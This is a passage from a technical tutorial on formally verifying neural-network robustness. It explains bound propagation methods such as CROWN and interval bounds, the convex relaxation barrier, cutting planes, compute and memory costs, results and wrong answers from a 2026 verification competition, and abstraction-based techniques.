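Two such layers return the original $a$ and $b$, so the true range is still $-1$ to $1$ after any even number of layers. But the absolute values of the weights in each row add up to $\sqrt2$, so the intervals double in width every two layers. After 20 layers they run from $-1{,}024$ to $1{,}024$. CROWN, which tracks how each quantity depends on the inputs, gets the exact range.

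Wider layers raise the growth factor. If a neuron has $n$ inputs with weights of size about $1/\sqrt n$, a common scale at the start of training, the absolute weights add up to about $\sqrt n$, which is 16 for a layer of 256 neurons. Interval propagation covers the case where all $n$ inputs move in the worst direction at once. This can happen in the first layer, where the inputs are pixels that vary independently, but the inputs to later layers are neurons that all depend on the same pixels and usually cannot all reach their worst values together.

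### Interval bounds inside CROWN

CROWN is exact for linear layers and loses accuracy only at unstable ReLUs. The loss depends on the computed range of the neuron's input, from $l$ to $u$. The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at zero, where the gap between them is

$$\frac{u\,|l|}{u+|l|} .$$

The gap is 0.5 for a range of $-1$ to $1$ and 5 for a range of $-10$ to $10$. Loose ranges in one layer therefore produce loose lines, which make the ranges in the next layer looser still.

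Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this effect while splitting a network's weights between two graphics processors to save memory. Computing CROWN's ranges for some hidden neurons would have required the processors to communicate repeatedly, so the researchers used interval bounds for those neurons and kept CROWN for the final calculation. They compared the resulting output bounds with those of ordinary CROWN on networks with 256 neurons per layer.

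In two-layer networks, where the substitution affected no hidden ranges, the limits agreed to within rounding error. In two four-layer networks, the limits moved by 2.5 to 5.6. In a six-layer network, the lower limit moved by up to 792 and the upper limit by up to 750. Between the four-layer and six-layer networks from the verification competition, the error grew about 12 to 14 times per layer. This is close to the rough estimate of 16, but two separately trained networks are too few to confirm it.

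The results remained sound, because an interval that is too wide still contains every value the neuron can take, and lines drawn over the wider range still enclose the ReLU. But a robustness proof needs a positive lower bound on every margin, and a bound that drops by 792 stays positive only if it started above 792. Otherwise the verifier returns "unknown" or begins a search with almost every case unresolved.

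### The convex relaxation barrier

Better lines can reduce the error at each ReLU, but only up to a point. The tightest convex shape around a ReLU's graph between $l$ and $u$ is a triangle. Its top edge is CROWN's upper line and its two lower edges are the ReLU itself, but CROWN uses only one lower line at a time. Suppose a verifier applies these triangles to every neuron and solves the resulting problem exactly. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that no method in a large family, which includes CROWN, can give tighter bounds than this verifier does. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

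Reaching the barrier takes a lot of computation. The verifier must solve linear programs to find the best $l$ and $u$ for every hidden neuron, layer by layer, before solving the one for the output. (Optimised slopes can beat a linear program only when it takes looser values of $l$ and $u$ as given.) Salman and colleagues estimated that checking ten images on a network with 10,000 neurons would take about 100,000 linear programs, or 11 days on one machine at 10 seconds each. They used a cluster of 1,000 machines and more than 22 years of processor time.

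For each of ten images, they found the certified radius, which is the largest $\varepsilon$ that the triangles could certify, and the attack radius, which is the smallest at which projected gradient descent changed the network's answer. This attack repeatedly adjusts the image in the direction that most lowers the network's score for the correct label. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attack radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for networks trained normally or on attacked images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the ratio was 1.5 to 2.

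The table gives the median gap for three fully connected MNIST networks, as a percentage of the attack radius. A gap of 50% means the verifier certified half the radius at which the attack succeeded.

| Network | Trained normally | Trained on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 100 neurons | 46% | 33% |
| 9 layers of 100 neurons | 57% | 64% |
| 9 layers of 500 neurons | 63% | 79% |

The gap widened with both depth and width. In normally trained convolutional networks for the same digits, it rose from 53% to 69% as the width increased eightfold. The CIFAR-10 networks showed no steady trend, with the gap going from 39% to 52% and then down to 33% as the width doubled twice. With only ten images per network, small differences mean little.

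Part of any gap between the attack and the triangle relaxation could come from a weak attack that misses nearby counterexamples. Salman and colleagues also ran a complete verifier, with a one-hour limit, on a network with two layers of 100 neurons. At a radius of 0.02, the attack succeeded on 10.1% of the test images (counting those the network already got wrong), and the triangle relaxation failed to certify 26.4%. The complete verifier failed to certify only 13.5%, so about 13 of the 16 percentage points between the attack and the relaxation came from the relaxation. A method from the same family that used much less compute failed to certify 35.1%, so solving the relaxation exactly helped, but not enough to close the gap.

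These figures are for the verifiers and attacks of 2019. The barrier also applies only to bounds computed without splitting. Salman and colleagues suggested several ways around it, such as branch and bound, or relaxations that account for interactions between neurons.

### Relaxations that use more information

The triangle relates a neuron's output only to $z$, the sum it receives. In the two-neuron network of the previous section, where $p = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$ and $q = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$, this restriction keeps the upper limit on $p+q$ at 3. A verifier can do better by using the individual inputs. If $p$ is off, it is 0, which is at most $b+1$. If $p$ is on, it equals $a+b$, which is also at most $b+1$. The same reasoning shows that $q$ is at most $1-b$, so

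$$p + q \;\le\; (b+1) + (1-b) = 2 .$$

This is the true maximum, and finding it took no splits. The network made of twenty copies needed about 3.5 billion leaves under the earlier method. It now needs no splits either, because each copy contributes at most 2, so the total is at most 40.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops constraints of this kind, which still treat one neuron at a time. Its fast algorithm outperformed the strongest possible method restricted to triangles. But a neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many of the new constraints, so a verifier has to add them selectively.

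Multi-neuron relaxations bound several neurons together. In the example, the two neurons' inputs add up to $2a$, so they can't both be close to 2. A verifier that uses this fact while checking the pair's four on-off combinations also finds that $p+q$ is at most 2. But a group of $k$ neurons has $2^k$ combinations, and many of these methods need a linear programming solver, so they lose the speed of bound propagation on graphics processors.

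### Cutting planes

Cutting planes are extra constraints that tighten a relaxation without excluding anything the network can do. They come from mixed-integer programming, where some variables must be whole numbers. A verifier can describe each unstable neuron with a variable $s$ that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The relaxation lets $s$ take any value between 0 and 1. In the two-neuron example, it permits $p = 1.5$ at $a=1$, $b=0$ by setting $s$ to 0.75. A cutting plane rules out some of these impossible fractional solutions, and it can involve neurons in any layers.

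Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced GCP-CROWN in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*. It uses multipliers to add cutting-plane constraints to bound propagation, much as Beta-CROWN adds split constraints. A commercial solver, with its own branching switched off, searches for cutting planes on CPUs while branch and bound runs on a GPU and adds new cuts as the solver finds them.

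GCP-CROWN averaged about 2,600 branches on the 100 properties for which Beta-CROWN had averaged about 208,000. The average time fell from 118 seconds to 4, and GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve every property in that benchmark. On a harder set of 30 properties, three of which an attack had already refuted, GCP-CROWN proved 23, while the best tools in the 2021 competition had proved 11.

The gains were smaller elsewhere. On one larger CIFAR-10 network, the verifier certified 48.5% of images, up from 46.5%, but its average time rose from 32 to 58 seconds. Based on the attack results, at most 65% of the images could be robust.

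The commercial solver is the weak point on large networks, where it may not return any cuts before time runs out. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, avoid it with a method called BICCOS, which derives cuts from the search itself. Suppose the verifier settles the case in which neurons 1 and 3 are both off. Any violation must then have at least one of them on, so the verifier can add

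$$s_1 + s_3 \ge 1$$

to every other case, including those where it has not yet split either neuron. BICCOS also tries to drop neurons from each cut, because a cut with fewer neurons excludes more. Zhou and colleagues report that it produces hundreds of useful cuts and helps on large image classifiers that the solver-based method could not handle.

### Multi-neuron bounds for a few neurons

A verifier can also reduce computation by using multi-neuron bounds only where they are likely to help. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, adapt the scoring rules that verifiers use to choose splits, and bound high-scoring neurons jointly in groups of only two or three. The computation grows quickly with group size because their method considers $3^d - 2d - 1$ combinations for a group of $d$ neurons, or 4, 20 and 72 for groups of two, three and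 four.

They tested the method in Marabou, an established verifier, on 344 robustness queries about small MNIST networks, with a limit of nearly four hours per query. Marabou solved 202 queries with its usual single-neuron bounds, 301 with the partial method and only 94 with the full version, which used multi-neuron bounds for nearly every neuron. The full version did best on one network with multiplication and softmax functions, where it solved all 36 queries, against 29 for the partial method and 10 for the usual bounds, but it took nearly two hours per query on average.

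Shmuel and Katz tested two networks with 100 neurons per layer, one with five layers and one with eight, on 100 images at the same radius. With its usual bounds, Marabou solved 97 queries on the five-layer network and 33 on the eight-layer one. With the partial method, it solved 100 and 98. When it bounded nearly every neuron in groups, it solved 40 and 0. A better relaxation can therefore postpone the drop in solved queries as depth increases, if computing it takes less time than it saves.

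### Unstable neurons

Parameter count poorly predicts how hard a property is to verify, because only unstable neurons add relaxation error or need to be split.

Enlarging the input region creates more unstable neurons. For a first-layer neuron with weights $w$, let $z_c$ be its input at the centre of the region. If every pixel can change by up to $\varepsilon$, the neuron is unstable when

$$|z_c| < \varepsilon \sum_j |w_j| .$$

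If a neuron has 784 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.05 and $z_c = 1$, the absolute values of its weights add up to 39.2. At $\varepsilon = 0.02$, its pre-activation can move by up to 0.78, so the neuron stays on. At $\varepsilon = 0.03$, it can move by up to 1.18, which is enough to switch the neuron off, so the neuron is unstable. In later layers, the computed ranges also include error accumulated from earlier layers, so a verifier may have to treat a neuron as unstable even though no input in the region would switch it.

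Salman and colleagues tested a complete verifier on one normally trained network with two layers of 100 neurons, keeping the weights fixed as they enlarged the region. After an hour, the verifier had left 3% of the test images unresolved at a radius of 0.02, 28% at 0.03 and 41% at 0.05.

Training also affects how hard a network is to verify. Salman and colleagues ran the same complete verifier on two networks with that architecture at a radius of 0.1. It resolved every image for a network trained to be easy to certify, but left 18% unresolved for one trained on attacked images. Surprisingly, their own linear programs tended to take longer on robustly trained networks. They suggest this may be because those programs, unlike the complete verifier, did not exploit stable neurons. These comparisons are indirect evidence, since they vary the region or the training and do not relate difficulty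 to the number of unstable neurons.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested networks that differed even more in size. Their verifier generated about 50,000 cases in ten rounds on a six-layer network with 1.5 megabytes of weights, but it proved a property of an image classifier with 95 megabytes of weights without splitting. The two properties were different, so the comparison does not show that the larger network is generally easier to verify. Memory use on the smaller network did not follow its parameter count. It peaked at about 1.5 gigabytes, almost all of it for the slopes that the verifier stores for each neuron in each open case.

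The number of unstable neurons determines the maximum number of cases, but the actual number can be far lower. The twenty copies have 40 unstable neurons whether the verifier needs 3.5 billion leaves or none. The count also applies only to activation functions made of straight pieces, such as the ReLU. Most language models use smooth activation functions, which are not exactly linear over any range that matters, so every neuron adds some error. The amount depends on the width of the neuron's range and how sharply the function bends within it.

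## What verification has cost at each network size

The work in a branch-and-bound search is the work to bound one case multiplied by the number of cases. Network size largely determines the work per case. The number of cases also depends on the property being verified, how the network was trained and how tight the bounds are, and can range from one to more than any computer could handle.

### Arithmetic

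A fully connected network with $L$ layers of $n$ neurons each and $n$ inputs has $n^2$ weights per layer. A forward pass uses each weight once, so it takes $Ln^2$ multiplications. Interval propagation uses each weight twice, once for each end of an interval, so it takes $2Ln^2$.

CROWN takes far more because it works backwards from every neuron separately. For one neuron in layer $k$, it carries a list of $n$ coefficients back through about $k$ layers, and each step takes $n^2$ multiplications. The $n$ neurons in that layer therefore take about $kn^3$, and all the layers together take

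$$\sum_{k=1}^{L} k\,n^3 = \frac{L(L+1)}{2}\,n^3 \approx \frac{L^2n^3}{2} .$$

Every neuron needs both a lower and an upper limit, which doubles the total to about $L^2n^3$, the order of growth given earlier. This is the work of a forward pass multiplied by $Ln$, the number of neurons in the network. A branch-and-bound search that recomputes every limit in each of $B$ cases takes about $B L^2 n^3$.

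The table gives the totals for ten layers of 1,000 neurons. The times assume a processor that does ten trillion multiplications a second without waiting for data, so real programs take longer.

| Method | Order | Multiplications | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | $Ln^2$ | $10^7$ | 1 microsecond |
| Interval propagation | $2Ln^2$ | $2 \times 10^7$ | 2 microseconds |
| CROWN, with limits for every neuron | $L^2n^3$ | $10^{11}$ | 0.01 seconds |
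| Branch and bound, 100,000 cases | $B L^2n^3$ | $10^{16}$ | 17 minutes |

A verifier can avoid much of the work in the last row by keeping the hidden neurons' limits and recomputing only the output's for each case. This works because limits that hold over the whole region also hold in every part of it. It takes about $Ln^2$ multiplications per case, or $10^{12}$ for 100,000 cases, but the limits are looser, so the search may need more cases. Optimising the slopes adds more work because each adjustment requires another pass.

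The work per case grows steeply with width, but the number of cases can grow much faster. Each additional neuron the verifier has to split can double the number of cases, so ten more such neurons can multiply the work by 1,024, slightly more than making every layer ten times wider would. The orders in the table are too high for convolutional networks, the usual design for images, because each of their neurons connects to only a small patch of the previous layer.

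### Memory

CROWN has to store the network's weights and tables of coefficients, and both grow with the square of the width. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested four-layer networks, doubling the width from 4,096 to 8,192 neurons raised peak memory from 3.8 to 14.8 gigabytes. Splitting the wider network's weights between two graphics processors reduced peak memory to 9.8 gigabytes on each, without changing the bounds.

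Once a search begins to split neurons, the slopes take up most of the memory, as they did on the six-layer network described earlier. Peak memory on that network rose with the number of cases the verifier processed at once, from 212 megabytes for batches of 512 to 1,537 megabytes for batches of 4,096. At about 0.37 megabytes per case, a 24-gigabyte graphics card could process about 65,000 cases at once. Splitting the weights between two processors did not reduce memory use on this network.

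The slopes can fill memory even when there are few cases. A small vision transformer with 0.3 megabytes of weights needed about a gigabyte for a search with 78 cases. The 95-megabyte image classifier mentioned earlier needed more than four gigabytes for its slopes, even without splitting. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that researchers who want to use several processors should now divide the slopes among them.

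### The collision-avoidance networks

The 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks have the longest record of verification times. The standard set pairs them with ten properties to make 186 instances. Ladner and colleagues note that verification originally took from seconds to days, and that some instances never finished.

In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance, producing 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. One of them, PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA List, took less than three seconds on each of the first 45.

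Verifying these networks still requires some search. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, uses a standard attack to look for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and optimised slopes. It never splits a neuron, and it solved 92 of the 186 instances.

### Results on larger networks

The 2026 winner was alpha-beta-CROWN, which combines optimised slopes, split multipliers and cutting planes. The table gives its results on seven benchmarks, in order of network size. The time limits for the last two are averages.

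| Networks | Parameters | What varies in the input | Limit (seconds) | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 flight measurements | 116 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Every pixel | 100 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Every pixel | 480 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Every pixel | 100 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
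| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Every pixel | 100 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 numbers | 600 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | From one pixel to all | 1,200 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The tool solved every instance for the smallest networks and for the two largest kinds, and had the most trouble with those in between, so the share of solved instances did not fall steadily as the networks got larger.

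The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks are residual networks, a common kind of image classifier, with 100 and 200 labels. The benchmark's designers removed the images that plain CROWN could verify, so the unsolved share describes harder instances, not typical images. On TinyImageNet, alpha-beta-CROWN took little more than a second to find most counterexamples and 20 to 40 seconds to complete most proofs. SuperSimple found as many counterexamples as alpha-beta-CROWN on CIFAR-100 (33) and nearly as many on TinyImageNet (35), but it proved no properties on either.

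The traffic sign classifiers show the same contrast. Almost all their weights are either $+1$ or $-1$, so the networks take little compute to run. Alpha-beta-CROWN refuted 36 of the 45 properties, most of them within a few seconds, but no tool proved any.

### Why the largest verified network is a poor measure

VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, is the largest network in the competition. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 15 of the network's 18 properties in 9 to 26 seconds each. The other three took 1,051 to 1,103 seconds each. Two other tools, PyRAT and NeuralSAT, proved the same 15 properties but none of the other three.

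The properties range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 pixel values. Ladner and colleagues do not list how many pixels vary in each instance, so we can't tell whether the three slow proofs covered larger regions. But a one-pixel property should be much easier to verify, because each neuron in the first layer takes input from only a three-by-three patch of pixels. The layer has 64 neurons at each of its 224 by 224 positions, so a single pixel can affect at most $9 \times 64 = 576$ of its roughly 3.2 million neurons. The rest keep fixed values that the verifier can compute with an ordinary forward pass. More neurons vary in later layers, but the verifier reaches those layers with very little accumulated error.

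The vision transformers have about 1,800 times fewer parameters than VGG16. The designers kept them small, with two or three layers and three attention heads, and replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with a simpler one. The models classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Each of the 200 properties lets every pixel change by up to 1/255 of its range, and alpha-beta-CROWN left 77 of them unsolved. Part of the difference from VGG16 arises because the designers removed images that a CROWN-like method could easily verify. The benchmark includes no full-sized transformer.

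One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties, at about a second each. The benchmark's designers had removed every image for which a strong attack found a counterexample, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so alpha-beta-CROWN's 123 proofs are a safer measure of how many of these properties verifiers can prove.

The biggest lattice networks have 67 million parameters, most of them zero, but only two inputs, and alpha-beta-CROWN settled each network in less than eight seconds. With so few inputs, a verifier can divide the input region into small pieces instead of splitting neurons.

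Totals across benchmarks are no better as a measure. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%, but 1,080 of those instances come from one benchmark of very small text classifiers. There, a language model converts a sentence, such as a question to a medical chatbot, into a list of numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters sorts the list into one of two classes. Each property covers a box, meaning a range for each of 30 numbers, that contains several rewordings of a sentence. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 1,080 instances, but the proofs cover only the small classifier, not the language model or any rewording that the language model maps to a point outside the box.

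### Timeouts at a fixed limit

A more uniform test used six networks that researchers had trained to be easy to certify, with some loss of accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report the results of running alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (4.99%) timed out, using almost 35 days of running time without producing an answer.

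The six networks form three pairs, each with a standard and a wider version of the same seven-layer design.

| Images and permitted change per pixel | Timeouts, standard width | Timeouts, wider |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 6.58% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.34% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.36% | 4.01% |

Widening the network more than doubled the timeouts in one setting and made almost no difference in another. The timeout rate was also lower for the larger CIFAR-10 region than for the smaller one, although enlarging the region for a fixed network raises the rate. The difference is probably due to training. The networks for the larger region classify only about 57% of ordinary images correctly, compared with about 84% for the others, which suggests that training restricted them more heavily. They also misclassify more images from the start, and those images need no search.

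The timeouts make it hard to tell whether the wider network is less robust or only harder to verify. At 2/255, the verifier certified 66.04% of images for the standard network and 60.28% for the wider one. If every image that timed out were robust, the figures would be 72.62% and 74.61%, and the wider network would have the higher figure.

The organisers built a competition benchmark from 60 of these queries, including 18 that had timed out. With an average limit of six minutes, alpha-beta-CROWN solved 38, finding 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. SuperSimple also found 11 counterexamples, but again no proofs.

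### Hardware, algorithms and benchmarks

Verifiers have become much faster on the collision-avoidance networks, but faster machines, better algorithms and changes in the tests can all make results look better. Machines account for little of any change since 2024. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) list the same three types of rented machine as the 2026 organisers, and alpha-beta-CROWN ran on the same type in all three years. But some other teams changed type. PyRAT ran without a graphics processor in 2024 and 2025 and with one in 2026, so an improvement in its results would not come only from its algorithms.

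Computers have improved a great deal over the longer period, but verifying the collision-avoidance networks quickly doesn't require a graphics processor. A tool called nnenum proved all 139 true properties within the 116-second limit, using 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor.

The best evidence on how much algorithms matter comes from running two methods on the same properties, as in the tests of cutting planes described earlier. In the 2025 competition report, the developers of alpha-beta-CROWN say that a newer method, which discards parts of a region once it has ruled out violations there, cut running time by more than half on controller stability properties. The 2026 competition included a benchmark of this kind, based on a simulated drone, whose network has only 275 parameters. At this size, the choice of algorithm matters far more than the number of parameters. Alpha-beta-CROWN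 and Vibecheck, a verifier written mostly by an AI system, solved all 80 instances, while no other tool solved more than nine.

Some changes to the benchmarks have made them easier, and others have made them harder. The CIFAR-100 set dropped two of its four original networks, which made it easier, but its designers also removed images that were too easy to verify. Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, makes old instances harder by rewriting a network to compute the same function with more unstable neurons. Since the function and the property stay the same, this is direct evidence that unstable neurons make verification difficult. Alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances in that benchmark, including the original ones, while PyRAT solved 94 and SuperSimple solved 52.

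These changes make it hard to measure how fast the size of network that tools can handle has grown. The largest network in the 2026 competition, VGG16, dates from the 2022 edition. A tool's score on each benchmark is relative to the best tool that year, so scores from different years are not comparable. Among their ideas for future competitions, Ladner and colleagues list benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

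### Wrong answers

A verifier's proof is reliable only if the verifier's code is correct. In the main track of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools received penalties for wrong answers. Agate, a new tool, received 955, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT received 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox two, and alpha-beta-CROWN and CORA one each.

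These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. The organisers usually detect a false proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample, so a tool can get credit for properties it has not proved. SobolBox, for example, samples a network's outputs, searches for the extremes and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer says this method is unsound, but the competition accepted 204 of its "proofs" and penalised it only twice, both times on the same benchmark. Many of those 204 properties are true, because sound tools proved them.

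Benchmarks with known answers provide a stronger test. One of them translates 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, into networks, using a construction like the one in the NP-completeness proof. Four tools solved all 100 correctly, but the formulas have at most 100 variables, so the result is only weak evidence of how the work would grow.

SoundnessBench contains deliberately hidden counterexamples that standard attacks have difficulty finding, so a verifier that reports a proof whenever its attack fails will make mistakes. The 2026 version has 60 instances on networks with about 1.7 million parameters. Alpha-beta-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and 14 proofs, and Vibecheck found 39 and 14. SuperSimple, which relies on a standard attack, found no counterexamples. NeuralSAT received eight penalties, all on instances that have a counterexample.

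On SoundnessBench, alpha-beta-CROWN needed less than a second for each proof but between 20 and 113 seconds for each counterexample. Showing that a fault exists is therefore not always quick, particularly when someone has tried to hide it. Alpha-beta-CROWN also received its only penalty on this benchmark. No tool gave a valid answer to the penalized instance, which suggests that alpha-beta-CROWN submitted a counterexample that failed the check.

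Errors can also come from software that a verifier depends on. In 2024, the developers of alpha-beta-CROWN found that Marabou, which finished third that year, was unsound on the vision transformers. Brix and colleagues explain that Marabou passed part of each problem to the commercial solver Gurobi, which could report that no violation was possible when a counterexample should exist.

### Rounding errors

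Most verification algorithms analyze a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but computers round numbers. If an output is very close to the permitted limit, the exact network can satisfy a property that the running program violates, or the reverse.

Earlier competitions dealt with rounding by accepting counterexamples that broke the stated constraints by a small amount. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the problem. A property can hold throughout a region and fail just outside it, so one tool could earn points for proving the property and another for finding a counterexample to it.

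Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the region, and the organisers compute the output with one fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property only when they allow a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the result doesn't count as evidence against another tool's proof. The organisers acknowledge that this is a compromise, because their own reference program also rounds.

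A verifier can allow for rounding by widening every bound slightly at each step. PyRAT's developers say it allows for rounding soundly on CPUs, but they do not claim this for GPUs, which the fastest tools depend on. The organisers eventually want to require every tool to supply a proof that a separate program can check.

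## Abstractions that let verification reach larger networks

Verifiers reach larger networks mainly by reasoning about something simpler than the network itself. An abstraction of a network $f$ over an input region $X$ is an object $\hat f$ that gives, for each input, a set of possible outputs that always includes the true one:

$$f(x) \in \hat f(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in X .$$

If every output that the abstraction $\hat f$ allows meets the required condition, so does every output of $f$, which proves the property. A failed proof doesn't show that the property is false, because $\hat f$ may allow bad outputs that $f$ never produces. Researchers call an input that violates the property only in the abstraction a spurious counterexample.

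Verifiers can abstract the sets of values that neurons take, or shrink the network by merging neurons. They can also cut the network into parts and abstract what passes from one part to the next.

### Boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra

Abstract interpretation, a technique from program verification, encloses all the values a layer can produce in a larger set with a simple shape, then passes that shape through the network layer by layer. Interval propagation uses boxes, which have one interval per neuron and so don't record how the neurons are related.

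A zonotope avoids this by writing every neuron's value in terms of shared unknowns:

$$x_i = \beta_i + \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\epsilon_j, \qquad -1 \le \epsilon_j \le 1 .$$

The numbers $\alpha_{ij}$ and $\beta_i$ are fixed, and the same $\epsilon_j$ appear in every neuron's formula, so terms that cancel in the network also cancel in the bound. Weighted sums therefore introduce no error. Albarghouthi traces zonotopes to Girard's 2005 work on systems that mix continuous and discrete behaviour, and their first use on neural networks to Gehr and colleagues in 2018.

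In the two-neuron network from earlier, $a = \epsilon_1$ and $b = \epsilon_2$. Both neurons are unstable, with inputs between $-2$ and 2. The verifier encloses each ReLU's graph in a parallelogram and adds a new unknown to cover the error:

$$p = \frac{\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2}{2} + \frac12 + \frac{\epsilon_3}{2}, \qquad q = \frac{\epsilon_1 - \epsilon_2}{2} + \frac12 + \frac{\epsilon_4}{2} .$$

Adding them cancels $\epsilon_2$ and leaves $y = 1 + \epsilon_1 + \epsilon_3/2 + \epsilon_4/2$, which lies between $-1$ and 3.

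A polyhedron is any set described by linear inequalities, such as the triangles behind the convex relaxation barrier. The table compares the three shapes on this network.

| Shape | What the verifier stores | Range of $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Box | One interval per neuron | 0 to 4 |
| Zonotope | One centre per neuron, and a coefficient for each unknown | $-1$ to 3 |
| Polyhedron made of triangles | Three inequalities per unstable neuron | 0 to 3 |
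| True range | | 0 to 2 |

Each unstable neuron adds an unknown to the zonotope. After 10,000 unstable neurons, a layer of 1,000 neurons needs about 10 million coefficients. Albarghouthi notes that verifiers therefore drop some unknowns as they go. To stay sound, they have to replace the dropped unknowns with a wider interval, which again loses the connections between neurons. General polyhedra are more precise but require linear programming. As a compromise, CROWN uses a restricted polyhedron with one linear bound above each neuron and one below.

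Much of verifiers' success on large networks comes from these shapes. Alpha-beta-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, uses linear bounds. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) describes how PyRAT can combine boxes, zonotopes and linear bounds. When the shape is too loose, both tools can fall back on branch and bound.

### Merging neurons and refining the result

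A verifier can also replace the network with a smaller one. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) is an early example. A later rule, by Tobias Ladner and Matthias Althoff, removes neurons whose outputs have similar bounds over the region and adds an interval to the next layer to cover their possible contributions. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) describes this rule in detail.

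Suppose one neuron's output always lies between 0.98 and 1.00, another's between 0.97 and 1.00, and a neuron in the next layer multiplies them by 2 and $-1$. Together they contribute

$$2\,[0.98,\,1.00] - [0.97,\,1.00] = [0.96,\,1.03] .$$

The verifier can delete both neurons and add this interval to the next neuron's offset. The interval's width, 0.07, is the imprecision this simplification adds. The rule treats the deleted neurons as independent, so it works well only if they barely vary. In the two-neuron network, $p$ and $q$ both range from 0 to 2, and deleting them gives the same range as the box, 0 to 4.

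If the smaller network satisfies the property, the original does too. If the verifier finds a counterexample, it runs the original network on the same input. If the original also violates the property, the property is false. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, and the verifier restores some of the deleted neurons and tries again. This loop, called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, also comes from program verification. In the worst case, the verifier restores every neuron and still has to verify the original network after all the failed attempts.

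*DeepAbstract* (2020) groups neurons that behave alike on a set of sample inputs. The method could remove a larger share of larger networks with almost no change in accuracy, which suggests that larger networks contain more redundancy. But accuracy is an average, and the verifier has to allow for the largest possible difference between grouped neurons. Two neurons that agree on every sample may still differ on other inputs in the region being verified.

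The intervals in Ladner and Althoff's rule also hold only for the region used to compute them. An auditor who checks a different region has to compute new intervals and may have to merge different neurons.

### Checking the abstraction separately

If the code that shrinks the network has a bug, a correct proof about the small network may not apply to the original. Elboher and colleagues therefore propose a two-part proof that a separate program can check. The first part shows that the small network satisfies the property. The second shows that the small network is an abstraction of the original, which means the original satisfies the property too.

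For the small network, a version of the verifier Marabou records its search as a tree. A smaller network should give a smaller tree and so a much shorter proof. For the abstraction step, the checker needs to confirm that each added interval covers the neurons it replaced, which takes interval arithmetic, one layer at a time, with no search.

Elboher and colleagues' algorithm looks for a proof only after an ordinary verifier reports that the property holds for the small network, so it doesn't waste time writing proofs for abstractions that turn out to be too coarse. They argue that this approach should make proofs smaller, but leave the evaluation to future work. With any simplified account of a network, proving something about the account still leaves the task of showing that the result holds for the network itself.

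### Why independent parts are cheap

Proving the tight limit on $n$ copies of the two-neuron network took $3^n$ leaves when the verifier searched them together, but only $3n$ when it bounded each copy separately. Separate bounds lose nothing here because no two copies share an input, so all of them can reach their maximum at once:

$$\max \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max y_i = 2n .$$

A verifier can confirm this independence cheaply, since every weight that would connect two copies is zero.

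Trained networks rarely have such clean divisions, but approximate independence can be enough. Suppose stray connections let the other copies change each neuron's input by up to 0.01. A ReLU never magnifies a change, so each copy's output moves by at most 0.02. For twenty copies, the upper bound on the total rises from 40 to 40.4, still below the permitted 40.5, and 60 leaves suffice. If the inputs can change by up to 0.02, the bound becomes 40.8 and the proof fails.

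Separate bounds lose more precision when inputs are shared. If two copies receive the same $a$ and $b$ and the network subtracts one output from the other, the result is always 0, but separate bounds allow anything from $-2$ to 2. These bounds are still sound, though they ignore that the two outputs are always equal. The same loss of precision occurs in the later layers of an image classifier, whose neurons depend on many of the same pixels.

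### Contracts between parts of a network

Assume-guarantee reasoning cuts a network into consecutive parts and joins them with contracts. A contract is a statement about the values that pass from one part to the next. If $f$ first applies $f_1$ and then $f_2$, the verifier looks for a set $C$ such that

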